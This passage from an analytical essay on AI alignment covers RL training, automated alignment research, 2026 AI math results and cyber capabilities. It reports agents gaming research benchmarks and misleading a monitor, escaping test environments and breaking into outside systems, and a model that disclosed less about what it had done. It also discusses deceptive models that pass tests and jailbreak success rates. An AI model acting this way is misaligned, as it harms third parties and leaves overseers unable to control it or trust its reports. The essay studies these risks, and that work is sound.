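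Some of the most striking results come from tasks that involve many actions. *KARL* (2026) reports on training a model to do research with a search tool. After three rounds of training, a single attempt by the trained model was as good as the best of eight by the base model, and the trained model's best of two beat the base model's best of 16. *KARL* concludes that the trained model gained knowledge that the base model lacked.

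Other recent work supports the older view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the usual pattern in Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model. Training raised its success rate by 2.1 points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent with 64 attempts. The paper concludes that this kind of training enables the model to solve essentially no new problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training had changed models' final choice of words more than their internal representation of arithmetic errors.

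#### Rare abilities and new ones

Much of this disagreement is about how many attempts a model should get before it counts as unable to solve a problem. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1.2 per cent, and one that fails 16 times in a row could have a rate as high as 17 per cent. A result like *KARL*'s is therefore compatible with the base model being able to solve the same problems in a hundred attempts. But Yue and colleagues point out that random text would eventually contain any solution, so saying that the base model could solve a problem means very little without saying how many attempts it would need.

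Bits measure how rare an ability was before training, so they don't require a sharp line. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) supports this reading. It argues that when a base model overtakes a trained one, it does so because training shifts success between problems. This need not mean that the base model's abilities set an absolute ceiling.

Small improvements can also add up to a large one when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making simpler skills reliable enough to combine. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time. The overall gain is more than 9 bits, with less than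 one bit from each step.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found something similar at the level of individual words and word fragments. Where a trained model and its base model disagreed most, the trained model usually chose options that were already plausible under the base model, and rarely promoted very unlikely ones. But a text made of thousands of plausible choices can still be one that the base model would almost never produce.

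This supports the idea that many modest improvements can replace a single breakthrough. It is less reassuring about safety, since a harmful plan can also consist entirely of plausible steps, as in Taylor's example of the trading program.

### How far training moves a model

Trained models seem to stay fairly close to their base models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy a fixed set of examples. Both taught the new task about equally well, but reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's other abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the base model on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship.

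This happens because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it tends to reinforce solutions that the model was already close to using. The model therefore stays somewhat near its original behaviour, even when developers don't design the training to keep it there. Fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards examples it would never have produced.

A small average divergence still permits large changes in rare behaviour. Suppose a base model writes a certain harmful plan once in a million attempts and, after training, once in a hundred. If everything else stays in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.12 bits, even though the plan has become 10,000 times as likely, an increase of about 13 bits in log probability. A quantilizer's cap would rule this out for any q above 1/10,000, whereas a limit on average divergence might not. Shenfeld and colleagues also measure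 the divergence on the new task, so a low value there doesn't show that divergence is low in unfamiliar situations.

The difference between averages and caps affects useful behaviour too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the most average reward that a model can gain when it pays a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence:

gain in reward = λ × (KL divergence of the new model from the base model + KL divergence of the base model from the new one).

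Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the base model is right 1 per cent of the time, and λ is about 0.22. The best policy under this penalty is right half the time. Right answers become 50 times as likely, an increase of 5.6 bits, but the new model's average divergence from the base model is only 2.3 bits.

The same paper finds that drawing several answers and keeping the best comes close to this theoretical limit. A cleverer training method is therefore unlikely to get much more reward for the same average divergence. The paper also proves that when the reward is only a proxy, the true result gets worse as the proxy's errors grow and the penalty shrinks. This matches the results for Carey's full optimizers.

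A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't necessarily preserve that model's range of behaviour. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, the success rate with one attempt stayed about the same, but the success rate with 128 attempts was much lower than without it.

### A pretrained model as a stand-in for people

All these comparisons treat the base model as the starting point, but a base model is only a rough substitute for human behaviour. It has learned from text by millions of people with different knowledge and aims, and it can combine that knowledge and those aims in ways no individual would. Its measured ability also depends on how researchers question it. On MATH500, Yue and colleagues recorded a success rate of 34.5 per cent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Karan and Du recorded 49.8 per cent for the same model. That gap is about half a bit,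 almost as much as Karan and Du's method gained on that test.

Developers have also begun to build reasoning into the base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose pretraining includes a "reasoning stage". This model and other recent base models can solve hard problems without worked examples in the prompt, although they may need many attempts. Reinforcement learning may change such a model only slightly, but developers have already shaped it for problem-solving before that training starts.

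Training a model on another AI's output can move the starting point further. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, it solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts they were given. A developer could use this improved model as the anchor for the next round of training, then teach another model from the result. Each model would stay close to its predecessor, but the series would move steadily away from human behaviour.

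Most of these results also depend on problems with answers that a program can check. Karan and Du included one set of open-ended requests judged by another language model, and their method usually improved the scores. But such a judge is itself a proxy, and the experiment selected only for answers to which the base model gave high probability, so it didn't test what happens when a system searches hard for the answers the judge scores highest.

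The quantilizer's guarantee also requires an estimate of h, the risk of catastrophe under the base distribution. How often human plans have led to catastrophe is weak evidence about plans that a language model writes. So even a trained model that stays within two bits of its base model has a risk from the base model that nobody has measured.

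## Trials of AI systems doing alignment research

Alignment research is the task that people most often name as both decisive and within reach of AI systems that work much as people do. The reply from numbers requires a system about as good as a competent researcher, and Carlsmith's plan requires one at least as good as the best human experts. In trials and company records from 2026, AI agents did well when a program could score their results but badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they had answered a question.

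### Repairing ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of training bad behaviour out of language models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they repaired were small open ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does |
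|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure |
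| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to a monitor, which was also a copy of Opus 4.8. The monitor rejected any code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. An approved method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

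Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another has an ordinary average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on the second benchmark, its geometric mean is zero, so a method can't win by doing well on one benchmark alone. The evaluators also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

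For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, because a single flawed proxy was too easy to satisfy without fixing the failure. Several flawed proxies together were adequate for this amount of optimization.

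The repairs were often far from complete. Chen and colleagues tested parts of their set-up in two runs on sycophancy, and the full team of agents closed 23 per cent of the gap in one and 29 per cent in the other.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

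Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents could learn from each attempt, and their result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 takes 7.2 bits of selection, while picking the best of about four human ideas takes 2. Random variation in the scores also favours the larger group. If every method were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the top score among 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1 for the top score among four.

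On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the test for damage to other abilities. Experienced researchers would surely have fixed some of those ideas if they had seen the results. Chen and colleagues think the experiment supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

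#### How ordinary the methods were

The agents mostly used techniques from the human literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. An AI judge gave the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking novelty scores of 39 and 42, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In separate runs, agents had to keep proposing methods until the judge rated one novel enough, which raised the scores to 64 and 66. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

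For repairs of this kind, many attempts at ordinary ideas were enough, as we would expect if the reply from numbers is right. But the set-up did not require the agents to stay close to human practice. Their instructions were to raise the score, and a very strange method would have won if it had scored better and passed the checks.

The checks did matter, because a monitor that examined the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one cheating attempt reached the top three methods for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The count includes only cases that the monitor caught and another copy of Opus 4.8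 confirmed, so it would exclude any trick that fooled both. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to evade detection.

#### A weaker model training a stronger one

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the situation in the argument, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score in the Petri audits to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

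This is an impressive result for so little data, but the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for Petri, which was an independent test in the main experiments, so the 65 per cent may partly reflect training to the audit. A gap of two points on the index is also a poor proxy for the gap between human researchers and a superintelligence.

### Two questions without a score

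*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that no program could grade. An agent tried to answer the central research question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

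One question, fairly close to alignment research, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money to rent chips.

The AI systems did nearly all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. This fits the wider record on engineering tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to mastering it fifteen months later.

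The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and their conclusions went well beyond their evidence. In the study of tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

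#### Where the agents went wrong

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, with too little data, and dropped it when the test failed. It then did the same with the next idea, so it tended to end up with the weakest one. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the remaining 110 hours before its original deadline.

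Feedback didn't help much. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults the graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Two rejections are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a success rate as high as 78 per cent. The logs are therefore better evidence than the count, since they show both agents making the same mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. Unlike the other agents, it used up its budget in just over two days.

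The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. Still, the faults in the papers were not subtle. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

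None of this supports the claim that open-ended research requires an AI to depart from human-like behaviour, because people had already answered both questions and the agents fell short of a standard that good human researchers meet. The reply from numbers needs an AI that can match those researchers, and these agents didn't, at least in this kind of research. Running 10,000 copies wouldn't make up for that if they all abandoned good ideas for the same reason. If an occasional copy did write an excellent paper, somebody would still have to find it. The AI reviewer rejected every draft, but none of them was good, so nobody knows whether it would recognize a good one.

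### What the developers measure

AI companies have much more experience with automated research than any outside experiment can provide. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 days for every day of human work.

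People still guided the agents closely. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at these parts of research.

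Anthropic published its own measure later in September. It rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records such as Slack messages. No area had reached full autonomy, in which the AI would identify the problem itself, work out what to do about it and put a solution into use.

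The rise is steep, but outsiders can check little of it because the company rated its own work from its own records. A task can also count as AI-led even if choosing it was the hardest part of the work.

#### Supervising 30,000 agents

The number of agents is no longer the obstacle. Raj reports that about 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, three times the 10,000 artificial researchers in the earlier example. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reached a human. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so they wouldn't necessarily catch a safety study that was honest but wrong.

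Human attention is already scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, agents could do up to five times as much work in the same sessions. But people use those pauses to correct mistakes and give approval, so some of the extra speed would come from less supervision.

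#### Has research actually sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on Anthropic's claims. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers.

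Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Part of the difference may arise because some stages of research don't get faster when others do, and self-reports are also unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because few people responded and such questions seldom get well-calibrated answers.

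The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Even if the estimate is right, it is about capabilities research, so it doesn't show that alignment research has sped up. Suppose that alignment needs ten years of work at the old pace, and that programs can score the results of half of it. If agents do that half ten times as fast and the other half continues at the old pace, the work takes five and a half years. In that time, capabilities research at twice its old pace would make eleven years' worth of progress.

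The division of resources doesn't obviously favour alignment either. In one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12 per cent for research driven by AI. Computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips.

### Failures that nobody can score yet

People had already noticed and learned to measure all ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study. The argument is about a more capable system whose worst behaviour might appear only when it has a real chance to take control. A model that behaved well whenever it might be under test could pass every benchmark in the study. People could score agents on detecting such a model only if they already had a reliable way to tell it from an honest one.

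Chen and colleagues recognize much of this problem. They point out that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark for it. They suggest training a forecaster on the failures of past models to predict how the next model will fail, but it could easily miss the first failure of an entirely new kind.

They also expect harder failures to show up only in work that lasts for days. When five agents split 150 methods, each makes 30 attempts, which fit into two days if training takes half an hour. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take three months. Progress on capabilities might not slow down as much, because feedback is easier to get.

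Bad research is much less dangerous when people can see that it is bad. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes a programme that is known to have failed to find a solution from one whose errors nobody detects. The two rejected papers are failures of the first kind, because experts on the same questions saw what was wrong with them. But no expert would already have worked out how to align a system far more capable than any that exists. The agents in those two studies were at least candid about negative results, and a check of their logs and code found no significant attempt to misrepresent experiments, which is encouraging, although honest researchers can still make mistakes.

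These agents also aren't mild optimizers. They run on commercial models that developers have trained far beyond imitating human text, and the agents in the study of ten failures searched for the highest score they could get. If a later agent solves an open alignment problem, that alone won't refute either version of the argument, because the agent might be neither passively safe nor similar to human researchers in how it acts. OpenAI's agents proved to be neither in July 2026, when the company discovered that they had compromised its research infrastructure.

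## What the strongest systems in use have shown

If premise 4 is true, AI systems should become dangerous before they become decisively useful. The record of 2026 provides a rough test of this. That year the strongest systems made extraordinary progress in mathematics, where people can check their output most reliably, and in breaking into computers, where the systems can do the most obvious harm.

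### Proofs in bulk

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous open problem. At the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the arguments and says that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. Willison (2026) reports that the model was an internal version of GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He adds that there was no information on how many problems OpenAI had spent as much on without solving them.

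In September, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 to write the proof in Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for the work.

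On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. A result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

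On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code.

### What a computer check settles

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement in Mathlib rather than a similar one. Several separately written programs then checked the proof.

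Hardly anyone understands the proof yet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge adapted a 1969 method from a simpler branch of mathematics and that Claude took the crucial steps near the end. He says he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. A machine-written draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, so he released only the code.

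People confirmed in about a day a proof that would take them years to read. For this kind of output, it hardly matters how far the search departs from human mathematics, as supporters of checkable outputs had hoped. But the proof isn't decisive, so it isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can check a decisive output.

The check was also quick because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone had a proof. Checking OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, went less smoothly. On 26 October the company claimed to have proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, and five physicists agreed to review the 1,147-page manuscript. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show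 that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Even that didn't end the dispute. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post critical of the reviewers, rejects the claim that the work solves half of the prize problem and points out that OpenAI's supposed completion of the Standard Model of particle physics has no Higgs field. A computer can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because both sides can accept the proof and still differ over what the theorem means. A specification for safe AI would probably be much more like the Yang–Mills theorem, since nobody has spent a century and a half agreeing on how to state it, as mathematicians have with the Riemann hypothesis.

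The proof may also not match the document people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes paper claims a stronger estimate at one point than its Lean code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks that the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. Such a mismatch is a nuisance in mathematics, but in a design for a containment system it could lead engineers to build a version that nobody had verified.

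Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results in the October manuscripts came with formal proofs at first. By late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements or citations. Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with mistakes is probably higher because few people had read most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors.

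### The provability oracle in practice

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob doubted that using the provability oracle to settle the Riemann hypothesis would do much for AI alignment. AI has now helped settle it, and so far Bob looks right. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says it has no immediate practical applications. Knowing it is true doesn't stop a reckless developer from training a dangerous system or help a careful one align its own.

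The 2026 systems also lack the oracle's safeguards. They run on ordinary computers, write long explanations for people to read, and may choose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the October release, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, OpenAI has already let the AI propose theorems, which Bob warned Alice against.

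Some of the new mathematics could let more people build dangerous AI. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI presented a proof in November that the best possible method for multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about n^2.25 steps. The schoolbook method takes about n^3, which is 1,000 times as many when n = 10,000. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training a large AI model.

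The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, though, and some earlier methods that were fast in theory were slower in practice because that multiplier was so large. Root.cz notes that the new method's value will depend on how efficiently it runs on real hardware. If it runs well, training will become cheaper for everyone, including the least careful developers.

Mathematical skill can also undermine defences. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 in July using Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. Defenders can repair a weakness if they learn of it before attackers do, but an attacker who finds one has no reason to tell them.

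Recent progress in formal proof is more promising. Quanta Magazine reports that in early September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. This weakens one objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe hardware, that writing so many proofs would take too much effort. But Anthropic's agents had a published proof to work from, while the designers of a safe chip would still have to decide what to prove.

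#### A canary for dangerous AI?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may matter more for what it reveals about the system that found it than for its mathematics. Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, well below the usual level for weapons.

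Understanding AI also considers the opposite interpretation, that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky himself suggested in 2021 that a fairly shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture. Alpöge also steered the research towards a promising approach, so the proof isn't clear evidence of what Claude can do alone.

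### Danger in the same model

Astra provides direct evidence about a second ability. OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do in several fields. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines "High" cybersecurity capability as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. The company first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

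About a week after the ten mathematical results appeared, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model the first Critical designation on 1 September, seven months after the first High one. In expert-led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

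This model became impressively useful and seriously dangerous at the same time, but neither result is the kind that defines P or S. Resolving open problems in mathematics falls short of a pivotal act, as breaking into well-protected computers does of being able to disempower humanity. It would be unfair to conclude that danger came first by holding usefulness to the strict standard and danger to the looser one.

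The record fits the weakness version of the argument somewhat better. Astra can break into well-protected computers on its own, so it is no longer passively safe, even though it has done nothing decisive. But nobody has reported trying to use it for a decisive task, and the same skill could be valuable for defence. If Astra finds and helps repair enough flaws before other systems can exploit them, it will have made the kind of contribution Christiano hopes for.

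OpenAI's precautions limit how much of that work Astra can do. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

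The precautions can also fail, and a persistent attacker is another optimizer searching for mistakes in a proxy. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get around its rules, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards would have to fail too.

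Astra doesn't show whether developers could build the kind of uneven system Mateusz hopes for, one that is superb at mathematics but hopeless at breaking into computers. OpenAI trained Astra for many kinds of work, including programming. Its mathematical and hacking abilities may have a common source, as MIRI's remark about red and blue cars suggests, or they may have developed together because OpenAI wanted both.

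### Agents that went outside their tasks

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on real systems without permission. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that investigators later found unauthorized access to systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government. Another agent got around an internet filter to talk to a public chatbot. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google testified to New York City's council that its agents had escaped test environments three times and reached the live internet.

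Nobody gave these agents a malicious goal. OpenAI later built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs. This resembles the problem of optimizing a flawed proxy, and it fits Soares's argument that a system good at overcoming obstacles may treat its operators' restrictions as obstacles too.

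It is much harder to infer how often agents behave this way in normal use. The honeypot test used extremely difficult or impossible tasks, chosen to tempt the model into cheating. Developers run tens of thousands of agents at a time, so a handful of known incidents could reflect a very low rate per task, or it could reflect poor detection, since developers can only report what they notice. Even a low rate may not be reassuring, because one agent with the right access can do a lot of harm, and the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents.

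OpenAI responded partly with monitoring software that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. That is quick for a human security team but slow compared with how fast the agents work. The group that worked on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, an average of roughly 7,000 every 15 minutes.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", the company's term for giving up on hard tasks. But it was worse than the earlier model at disclosing what it had done, and it sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems,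 Saachi Jain, says "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The model hadn't quite met the standard for staying within its authorized scope and reporting its work to users.

This is roughly what a supporter of the argument would predict. Developers want a system that persists when a task is hard, and such a system is more likely to push past a limit. A model that gives up easily is crudely restrained, but it isn't a mild optimizer, because it stops when the work is difficult rather than when the result is good enough.

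But the trade-off didn't appear in OpenAI's comparison of the previous two models. Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it never attacked the surrounding systems in a test where Sol did so 56 per cent of the time. It also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several changes in training, including more careful grading. If both sets of results are right, behaviour improved with one step up in ability and worsened with the next, so more capable models aren't always less safe.

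That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's choice of tests. The company designed the honeypots after studying one incident and trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the model may do well in similar situations and badly in others. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, a model that went out of bounds 1 per cent of the time would have had a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. An outside tester using different scenarios might rank the two models the other way round.

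The shelved release is also little evidence on whether a system becomes useless when its optimization is limited in the way Taylor and Carey studied. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra to achieve more, found that it wouldn't reliably stay within bounds, and decided to keep it for further training. It didn't cap how far the model could move from a base distribution. No deployed frontier system is deliberately a mild optimizer, so there is no group to compare the ordinary ones with.

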